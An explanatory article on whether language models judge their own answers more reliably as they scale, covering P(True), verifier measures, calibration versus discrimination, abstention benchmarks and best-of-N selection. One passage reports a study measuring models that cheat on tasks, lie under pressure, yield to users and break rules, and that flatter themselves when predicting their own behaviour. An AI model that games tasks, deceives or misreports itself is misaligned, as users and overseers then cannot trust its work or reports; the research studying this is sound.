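# Whether language models get better at judging their own work as they scale

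## What self-evaluation is and how its reliability is measured

Self-evaluation is a language model's judgment of whether an answer it produced is correct or good. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from a large body of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can also assess answers, so developers have it draft several solutions and pick the best, or reread its own work and correct it. A model that checks answers is called a verifier, and checking its own answers is called self-verification.

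Researchers disagree about whether self-evaluation becomes more reliable with scale, meaning the size of a model or the computation used to train it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "reliable" can refer to several quantities, one of which can improve without the others.

### How a model checks its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, described a simple form of the procedure. The model first answers a question, say who the first president of the United States was. The researchers then put question and answer into a new prompt, label the answer as a proposed one, and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The model does not have to write anything further. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the researchers can read off the probability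 of "(A)" and treat it as the model's confidence, which they call P(True). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asks for the words "True" or "False" instead, and pools their common spellings:

P(True) = w(True) / (w(True) + w(False))

Here w(True) is the probability that the model gives to all the variants of "True" together, and w(False) the same for "False".

In other studies, the verifier gives its verdict in words. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had each verifier reason in writing about the problem and the proposed solution, then finish with "correct" or "incorrect". Experimenters can also turn a confidence into a verdict by setting a threshold. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers whose P(True) exceeded 0.5. The experimenters have a reference answer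 but don't show it to the verifier. They usually don't tell the model that the answer is its own, either. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied, so the checker could just as well be a fresh copy of the model.

These verdicts matter beyond the single answer because developers also use them as AI feedback to train or supervise models. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) warns that if a training loop treats accepted answers as examples to imitate, the model also trains on the wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and so learns to reproduce the errors that the verifier misses.

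### Is checking easier than solving?

According to one view, checking an answer is easier than producing one, and models get better at checking as they grow. The intuition comes from puzzles and mathematics. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid means trying many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly. Kadavath and colleagues studied models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and found that answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers in general. The difference widened with model size, which they took as a sign that verification improves faster than generation.

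Checking an answer can be easier than producing one even when there is no calculation to shorten. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them during training. In every family and at both sizes, the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. One plausible reason is that a true-or-false decision requires choosing between a few tokens, while an answer requires a whole sequence to be correct. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual case from computational ones such as Sudoku, and from an aesthetic case in which a model may prefer a better text to its own without being able to write it.

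The opposing view is that a checker with the same knowledge as the solver will repeat the solver's mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue this for questions about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. One can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back, but there is no such test for a reading of a scan. The verifier has to find the same feature in the image again, with a plausible answer already in front of it, and the check can "collapse into another judgment of nearly the same problem". Hiding the earlier answer did not help much. When the six models in the study retried the questions they had got wrong, without seeing their earlier answers, they made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Lu and colleagues also argue that checking an answer in specialised science takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it.

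On this view, scale would not obviously make self-evaluation more reliable. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it still makes looked right to a stronger solver. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 15 models checked one another's work, found that verifiers rejected a markedly smaller share of wrong answers when a more capable model had written them.

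Each view is correct about some tasks. Wei's own list includes adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as long as solving, and fact-checking an essay, which can take longer than writing it. Much depends on whether checking uses anything that solving did not.

The source of the wrong answers also matters. In the experiments with invented facts, researchers supplied the wrong statements that the models had to reject, so some of the evidence that checking is easy applies less directly to self-evaluation than it seems to. Davidson and colleagues remark that "Banana" is much easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London". In self-evaluation, the wrong answer is always one that was plausible enough for the model to generate. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them.

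### The measures

Four numbers describe a verifier that accepts or rejects. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right.

- The true acceptance rate, *T*, is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts.
- The false acceptance rate, *F*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of errors caught is 1 − *F*.
- Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right: *aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*).
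- Judging accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct: *aT* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*).

Many papers call *T* and *F* the true and false positive rates. The verifier gain is precision minus accuracy. Like the related generation-verification gap, it measures how much a model benefits from filtering its answers.

Precision and judging accuracy both depend on how accurate the solver is, so both can rise even if the checking doesn't improve. For example, a verifier that accepts every answer has a judging accuracy of *a*, which is 95% for a model that is right 95% of the time. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always guessing the more common verdict. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, (*T* + 1 − *F*) / 2, which is 50% for a verifier that accepts everything, no matter how accurate the solver is.

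Confidences need other measures. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches frequency: of the answers to which a model gives 70% confidence, 70% should be right. To get a single figure, the expected calibration error, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence into ten equal groups and average the gap between the confidence and the share that is right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

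AUROC = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

Ties count half, chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors, with an AUROC of 0.5. If the same model gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be very poorly calibrated.

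The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. The model that gives every answer 60% confidence scores 0.24, while the overconfident model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one scores 0.38. A good Brier score therefore does not guarantee that the confidences can be used to pick out mistakes.

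### Random and systematic errors

Those who doubt self-evaluation often say that a model cannot detect its systematic errors. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. The committee's notes make a further distinction that applies well to language models. Random error is defined relative to the average of infinitely many repeated measurements, which an instrument can approach on its own. Systematic error is defined relative to the true value or a trusted standard, which repeated measurements cannot supply. For example, stepping repeatedly on bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy will not reveal the correct weight.

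In the narrow sense, a language model's systematic error is a wrong answer that it gives repeatedly when asked in the same way. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's preferred answer to a question with 15 more drawn with some randomness. It calls an error self-consistent if the preferred answer is wrong and all 15 others mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. This cutoff is partly a matter of convention. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 95% of independent draws has only a 46% chance of giving it 15 times in a row, so many errors that a model repeats often count as inconsistent.

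When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, comparing the samples cannot expose the error, but asking the model directly whether the answer is true sometimes can. Tan and colleagues used P(True) to separate these self-consistent errors from right answers, and the AUROC ranged from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.75, depending on the model and the set of questions. A model can therefore assign less confidence to an error it makes every time than to its right answers.

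In the wide sense, a systematic error is a wrong answer that passes every check the model can run on its own. A check only counts if it accepts right answers, because rejecting everything would catch every error. It follows that "a model cannot detect its systematic errors" is true by definition and gives no information about any actual model. Experiments can establish how many errors a model cannot detect and whether larger models have fewer of them.

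A test can only set an upper limit on the errors a model is unable to catch, because nobody can run every possible check and another check might catch some of the errors that survived. Jin and colleagues show how loose this limit can be. They had the same models name a visual detail that would decide between the accepted answer and a rival, look for that detail with both answers hidden, and only then give a verdict. The false acceptance rate fell, although the models received no new outside information.

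"How large" is also ambiguous. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* writes the share of all answers that are wrong and undetected as *qβ*, where *q* is the error rate and *β* is the share of errors that the verifier misses (the *F* of the formulas above). The question can be about *qβ* or about *β* alone, and a larger model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### Two invented models

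Models A and B each answer 1,000 questions and check their own answers. Model A gets 60% of the questions right. It accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Model B, which is larger, gets 90% right. It accepts 98% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 480 | 882 |
| Right and rejected | 120 | 18 |
| Wrong and accepted | 120 | 60 |
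| Wrong and rejected | 280 | 40 |
| Judging accuracy | 76% | 92.2% |
| Precision | 80% | 93.6% |
| Accepted errors, share of all answers | 12% | 6% |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 69% |

Model A gives 480 + 280 = 760 correct verdicts and Model B gives 882 + 40 = 922, so judging accuracy rises from 76% to about 92%. Accepted errors fall by half, from 12% of all answers to 6%, and an accepted answer is safer to rely on if it comes from Model B. But Model A catches 280 of its 400 errors, or 70%, while Model B catches 40 of its 100, or 40%. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on whether "reliable" means letting fewer errors through or catching a larger share of the errors made.

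Judging accuracy can even fall when a checker lets fewer errors through. A checker with Model A's acceptance rates would pass 720 of Model B's right answers and 30 of its wrong ones. Accepted errors would halve again, to 3% of all answers, but judging accuracy would drop from 92% to 79% because the stricter checker would also reject 180 right answers. Whether the stricter checker is better depends on how harmful a missed error is.

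The fall from 70% to 40% could occur even if Model B judged every answer as well as Model A. Suppose Model A makes 400 errors. Model B answers 300 of those questions correctly, and its only errors are the other 100, where it gives the same wrong answers as Model A. If Model A accepts 60 errors from each group, its false acceptance rate is 20% on the 300, 60% on the 100 and 30% overall. If Model B judges the 100 shared errors exactly as Model A did, its overall rate is 60%.

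Real models show a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues studied 21 post-trained models and found that those that solved problems more accurately also tended to judge answers more accurately, but accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted from other model families fell slightly. This difference could arise because the errors that stronger models still make are harder to detect, or because models are biased toward their own way of reasoning.

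## Whether larger models know which of their answers are right

Stronger models could accept a larger share of their own wrong answers because they accept more answers in general. Confidence scores help to distinguish this leniency from an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the AUROC computed from them does not depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. If larger models are better at recognising their own mistakes, the AUROC should rise with scale.

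### How researchers read a model's confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is P(True), the probability it assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. In multiple-choice tests, researchers can also use the probability of the option the model chose. Both measures require token probabilities, which commercial services often do not provide. Researchers can instead ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number. They can also let the model decline a question or hand it to someone else, and treat either as a sign of low confidence.

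A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ a great deal in how well they separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 open models for an answer and a confidence score out of 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) used token probabilities and measured 0.89 for the same model and question set. The two studies drew different samples of questions, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that the probabilities contain information that the stated score leaves out.

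Whether a model abstains depends on how confident it is and how confident it has to be before it answers. Developers can change that threshold through training without making the model's confidence more accurate.

### The optimistic trend of 2022

Much of the optimism about scale goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who tested four models of the same design, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. They answered trivia questions, completed stories, did arithmetic, solved school mathematics problems and wrote short Python programs, then judged their own answers with P(True). Most measures of self-evaluation improved with size.

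Judgments also improved when the prompt first listed five answers that the model had drafted to the same question. For "Who was the third president of the United States?", the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then judges whether Monroe is correct. The list shows the model rival answers that it also treated as plausible. The gain was significant on all the short-answer tasks but smaller for programs and worked mathematics, where the drafts are long.

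The study also found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. When "none of the above" replaced one of the listed answers, even the largest model tended not to choose it, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. On programming tasks, the Brier score did not improve with model size, because the smallest models almost never wrote a working program and could score well by rejecting all of them.

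Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening their probabilities by the same amount for every task largely corrected this on three sets of questions. The result was encouraging for calibration, but it did not show that the models had become better at telling their right answers from wrong ones.

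### Discrimination in later models

Hu tested discrimination over a wider range of sizes, with five Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Hu wanted to know whether a model that changes its answer under pressure from other models could block the harmful changes. Harmful changes are those that replace a right answer, so to block them the model must know whether its first answer was right. The questions came from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, with 200 questions per test. The AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.78 at 7 billion, 0.73 to 0.77 at 14 billion, 0.76 to 0.83 at 32 billion and 0.81 at 72 billion. Hu concluded that the AUROC reaches a plateau.

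The jump at the bottom of this range is doubtful. In a separate test in the same paper, with 120 questions from each set, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 and 0.73, well above chance. The plateau has better support. On ARC-Challenge, the AUROC was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for the 72-billion one. On TruthfulQA, it was 0.68 and 0.67. However, the largest model answered at least 94% of the science questions correctly, leaving at most 12 errors in each sample of 200, so the estimates are imprecise. A large improvement over this tenfold increase in size looks unlikely, but the tests could have missed a small one.

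Extended reasoning did not raise the top score either. Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason step by step scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Hu also combined stated confidence with two measures based on token probabilities, but the combination did slightly worse on average than the best single measure.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, reached a similar conclusion with models from different families. They compared Ministral-3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, with three larger open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, the academic test MMLU and a set of medical entrance exams, and the researchers scored their confidence in nine ways. GPT-4.1 was roughly twice as accurate as the small model, but its P(True) did not separate right from wrong answers more reliably:

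| Questions | GPT-4.1 accuracy | Ministral-3-3B accuracy | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Ministral-3-3B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MMLU | 56% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Medical exams | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

When each model was scored with whichever of the nine methods worked best for it, the small model's lead widened, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.62 on MMLU and 0.74 against 0.67 on the medical questions. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates every model's score somewhat, and the five models come from different families, so they differ in training methods as well as size. Still, the model with the highest accuracy did not have the highest AUROC on any of the three sets.

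Each model in these studies judged only its own answers, so larger models may still be better judges of a given set of answers even though AUROC stays flat. GPT-4.1, for example, might tell Ministral's right answers from its wrong ones much better than Ministral can. But GPT-4.1's own errors are the ones that matter to someone relying on it.

Other studies did find improvement. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) introduces a confidence score for reasoning models and reports that the score's AUROC rose from 0.77 for a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.84 for a 120-billion-parameter one. In tests of factual knowledge, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) found that scale often improved discrimination, although one of Google's smaller Gemma 4 models outperformed a larger one.

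Results from the newest models are harder to interpret because the models make too few mistakes. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a pilot with 108 medical questions in which GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, but the small and older GPT-4.1 nano reached 0.87 and the newer GPT-5 nano only 0.64. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly, so its AUROC could not be calculated because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

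These results suggest that discrimination improves with scale in some model families and with some measures of confidence, but much less reliably than accuracy does.

### Why calibration can improve without discrimination

Larger models have a better record on calibration. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several earlier studies with this result and mostly reproduces it. One reason has little to do with self-knowledge, as Shen's figures for Google's Gemma 3 models on the school science questions show:

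| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

The calibration error fell by nine-tenths, while the AUROC stayed at about chance. In all 11 models Shen tested, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had risen close to their stated confidence, which hardly changed.

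Discrimination improved in the Qwen2.5 family, with AUROC on the same questions rising from 0.52 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.66 at 14 billion. Calibration improved far more, and its error fell from 0.497 to 0.023.

Researchers can also correct calibration after training, by testing the model on questions with known answers and rescaling its confidence to match. Shen proves that this cannot improve discrimination as long as the rescaling function *g* is strictly increasing. For any right answer with confidence *r* and wrong answer with confidence *w*,

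g(r) > g(w) exactly when r > w.

The correction therefore keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC, which depends only on that order, does not change. If the model gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one before the correction, it still does afterwards.

This limits what a user can do with well-calibrated confidence. Shen looked for confidence thresholds above which a model could answer alone, with 95% assurance that no more than 20% of those answers would be wrong. A person would answer the rest. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified. In one of them, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 99.8% of the science questions and got 8.1% of those wrong. Its error rate on all the science questions was 8.2%, so it qualified because it was accurate, and the threshold made almost no difference. Its confidence was more useful on TruthfulQA,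 where the threshold reduced the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%, but a person had to answer more than half of the questions.

Larger models are not always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the Qwen models' calibration error rose from 12.5% to 19.7% as model size increased. The uncertainty estimation method that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones was also among the worst calibrated on several models.

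### Whether models act on their confidence

A model could have a good internal signal of confidence and still make poor decisions with it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with two games in which models are not asked to rate their confidence. The approach comes from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial.

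In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and can either answer it or pass it to a teammate, whose record on similar questions is in the prompt. The aim is for the team to get as many answers right as possible. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman compared each model's decisions with which of the same questions it had got right in an earlier, separate test. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts.

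Some of the apparent skill could come from noticing that a question looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. The remaining correlation between being right and choosing to answer was at most 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When he used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead of correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, but few showed the ability on all question sets.

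Delegation brought little benefit in practice. A team gains from it only if it does better than its stronger member would alone, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, so their decisions understate how well they can judge their own uncertainty.

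The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered and a message that its answer was wrong, but not the answer itself. If it can tell what it would have said, it should give a different answer. Newer and larger models changed their answers more often after this message than after a neutral request to answer again, but at best about half as often as they should have.

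In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. Most could distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance, but this ability improved with general capability only among the Claude models, and most of those still had a lower AUROC than several models from the other families.

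In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models a series of nine contracts, with a dollar gained for each success and a dollar lost for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses to accept only about half of the contracts, and this caution raised its profits. Its AUROC did not rise, however, because it had not become better at telling which contracts to refuse.

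Results on longer tasks are similarly uneven. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared five models that estimated their chance of success while working through a task. The largest, Kimi K2.6, had the highest AUROC halfway through, 0.67, and reached 0.82 on completion. Among the three models in the middle of the range, AUROC did not track size or success rate.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

A model may predict its own success well without self-knowledge, by judging how hard each question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem in a 2022 study that trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on story completion. To test for self-knowledge, the researchers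 compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison much more systematically, but for behaviour instead of correct answers. They used nine evaluations to measure how often models did things such as give in to a user's objections, cheat on tasks, lie under pressure or break rules. They tested six small to mid-sized models and three leading ones, and ran the leading ones both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 12 entries in total. Each model then predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions.

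When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situations, the models' predictions of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the models were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do with the same questions, their answers predicted the individual model's behaviour equally well (0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves was more accurate (0.35). Asking a model about itself mainly made its predictions more flattering.

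The leading models were not measurably better than the smaller models at predicting their own behaviour from the exact questions. On four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with their behaviour, against 0.32 for the smaller models. They also predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Blandfort and Pawar therefore attribute the gains that did appear to better knowledge of how AI assistants behave in general, though their estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement in self-knowledge.

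This is weaker evidence about whether a model knows which of its answers are right. A model could be poor at predicting how often it gives in to pressure and still have more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The most relevant of the nine evaluations measured accuracy in different academic subjects, and the average accuracy of the other models predicted a model's results with a correlation of 0.83. The models mostly did badly in the same subjects, so only about 4% of the measurable variation was particular to the individual model, which left little for a model to know about itself specifically. For catching errors, general knowledge of what is difficult may work almost as well as self-knowledge, except where a model fails at something that most others do well.

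### Knowing more and knowing when to abstain

Among the most recent models, one can separate the two abilities with a benchmark that rewards silence over error. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of specialist factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without access to the internet. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Two of the measures are:

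Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The second is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. The company behind the benchmark now publishes results for a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, so current scores are not comparable with those from 2025.

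In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. These two figures are enough to work out its hallucination rate. Out of every 100 questions, it gets 79 right. For the net score to be 67, it must get 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. That leaves 21 questions that it did not get right, and it gave a wrong answer to 12 of them:

12 / 21 ≈ 57%

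The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The model with the most correct answers therefore still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, despite the instruction to abstain if unsure.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium reasoning setting, has a rate of 4%. If Claude Fable 5.2 could match this without losing any right answers, it would get about 1 question in 100 wrong instead of 12, and its net score would rise from 67 to about 78. Gemini does not simply refuse to answer, since a model that always abstained would have a net score of zero. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked the model, at a high reasoning setting, first on the benchmark in October, before Claude Fable 5.2 was released.

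A small model can also have a low hallucination rate, however. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. Such a rate can come from recognising errors, but also from training that makes a model decline whenever it has the slightest doubt. Excessive caution even lowers the rate, because right answers that the model withholds count among the questions it did not get right. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all, and it withholds 25 of its 30 wrong answers along with 20 right ones. It then gives 50 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so its hallucination rate is 5 out of the 50 questions it did not get right, or 10%. But it still gives 5 of its 30 wrong answers, or 17%, and withholds 20 right answers to avoid the other 25. To find out how much of Gemini's advantage comes from self-knowledge, testers would have to make both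 models answer the questions they declined and count how many they get right.

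## Choosing the best of a model's own attempts

A model can use self-evaluation to decline questions it would get wrong, but it can gain more by answering several times and keeping the attempt it judges best, because a right answer can then replace a wrong one. If larger models are better at recognising their own mistakes, they should also gain more from choosing among their attempts.

### How selection works

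The model first answers the same question several times, picking each token partly at random so that the attempts differ. It then scores each attempt, for example with a mark out of ten or with the probability it gives to the word "Correct". The system keeps the attempt with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of attempts. Some researchers instead keep a fixed share of the attempts, such as the top fifth. Others draw new attempts until the model accepts one, which is called rejection sampling.

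Interpreting the result requires knowing the accuracy of a single attempt, which is what choosing at random would achieve, and the share of questions with at least one right attempt, which even a perfect checker could not exceed. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer without judging any of the answers, is another useful comparison.

In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The model solved 67.0% of the issues in a single attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one worked for 79.0% of the issues. A procedure that screened the attempts with critiques and then compared the remaining ones in pairs chose a working attempt for 76.4%, gaining 9.4 of the 12 points that perfect selection would have added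 over a single attempt.

A model can produce many right answers without anyone being able to tell which ones are right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Suppose a problem has 100 possible answers, 99 of them acceptable, and the model proposes all 100 equally often no matter which one is bad. Almost every attempt is then acceptable, but even a million attempts give no information about which answer to avoid, so that information has to come from checking the answers.

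### Three ways to measure the gain

Much of the research on selection uses a measure from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. Their relative gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, then averages over the questions:

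relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

Suppose a model answers two questions 20 times each and then filters its answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Accuracy before filtering | 80% | 20% |
| Accepted answers | 9 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 7 wrong |
| Accuracy after filtering | 90% | 30% |
| Gain | 10 points | 10 points |
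| Gain divided by room | 50% | 12.5% |

The gap is 10 points and the relative gap is about 31%.

Verifier gain, the measure that Lu and colleagues introduced, pools the answers to all the questions. Of the 20 accepted answers, 12 are right, so precision is 60%. The accuracy of all 40 answers is 50%, so the verifier gain is again 10 points.

The verifier gain and the gap can differ when a verifier accepts more answers to one question than to another. Suppose it accepts all 20 answers to the first question and five to the second, one right and four wrong. Precision is now 17/25, or 68%, and the verifier gain has risen to 18 points. But the accepted answers to the first question are still 80% right and those to the second still 20% right, so the gap is zero. This verifier can tell an easy question from a hard one, which helps in deciding when to abstain but not in choosing among several answers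 to the same question. An AUROC computed over many questions has the same weakness, so a model can score well on discrimination and still be poor at selection.

Lu and colleagues checked their measure, verifier gain, against actual resampling. They paired 12 models in all 144 combinations of solver and verifier and let each solver try up to ten times. Verifier gain predicted which pairs improved more, and did so more accurately with ten attempts than with three. It is therefore a reasonable way to rank pairs, though it can overstate how much a given pair would improve.

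Both kinds of measure also depend on how accurate the solver is. With *a* for accuracy, *T* for the true acceptance rate and *F* for the false acceptance rate, subtracting *a* from the formula for precision gives

verifier gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. Dividing it by the room for improvement, 1 − *a*, gives a relative version. The table shows both for a verifier that always accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones:

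| Solver accuracy | Verifier gain | Gain divided by room |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6 points | 11% |
| 50% | 11.5 points | 23% |
| 80% | 6.5 points | 32% |
| 95% | 1.8 points | 36% |

The checking is equally good in every row, but as the solver improves from 50% to 95%, the absolute gain falls by more than four-fifths and the relative gain rises by more than half. Researchers who use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of scale from the same behaviour.

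### The gain in pretrained models

Song and colleagues tested models from several generations of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which have learned only to predict text, so that later training would not confuse the comparison. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the researchers compared several ways of judging:

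- The model gives a probability that the answer is "Correct".
- It writes a short justification and then a verdict or a mark out of ten.
- It compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance through a knockout tournament.

With some of these methods, especially the written mark, the relative gap rose with the computation used for pretraining, the initial training on text. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in that computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap, and that this amount differs between model families. They found no such trend in the absolute gap.

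The results for the seven Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K show both patterns. The written-mark columns are based on answers marked eight or higher, and the last column is based on the 20% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct".

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Gap, written mark | Relative gap, written mark | Gap, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −1.4 |
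| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 2.7 |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 4.6 |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 7.4 |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | −2.0 |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 4.8 |

The smallest model gained nothing from its own written marks. Song and colleagues think self-improvement requires a minimum ability to follow instructions and reason, and the rise in the gap from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters fits this. Above that size, the relative gap falls once and then rises to 15%, but the absolute gap barely changes.

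Much of the rise in the relative gap comes from the shrinking room for improvement. Accuracy rose from 50% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 75% for the 72-billion-parameter model, which halved that room. The same gain in percentage points would therefore have doubled as a share of that room, and the relative gap slightly more than doubled. Song and colleagues defend the relative measure by arguing that a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and that its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. This is a fair reason to use it, but a rising relative gap does not by itself show that the larger model catches a larger share of its errors.

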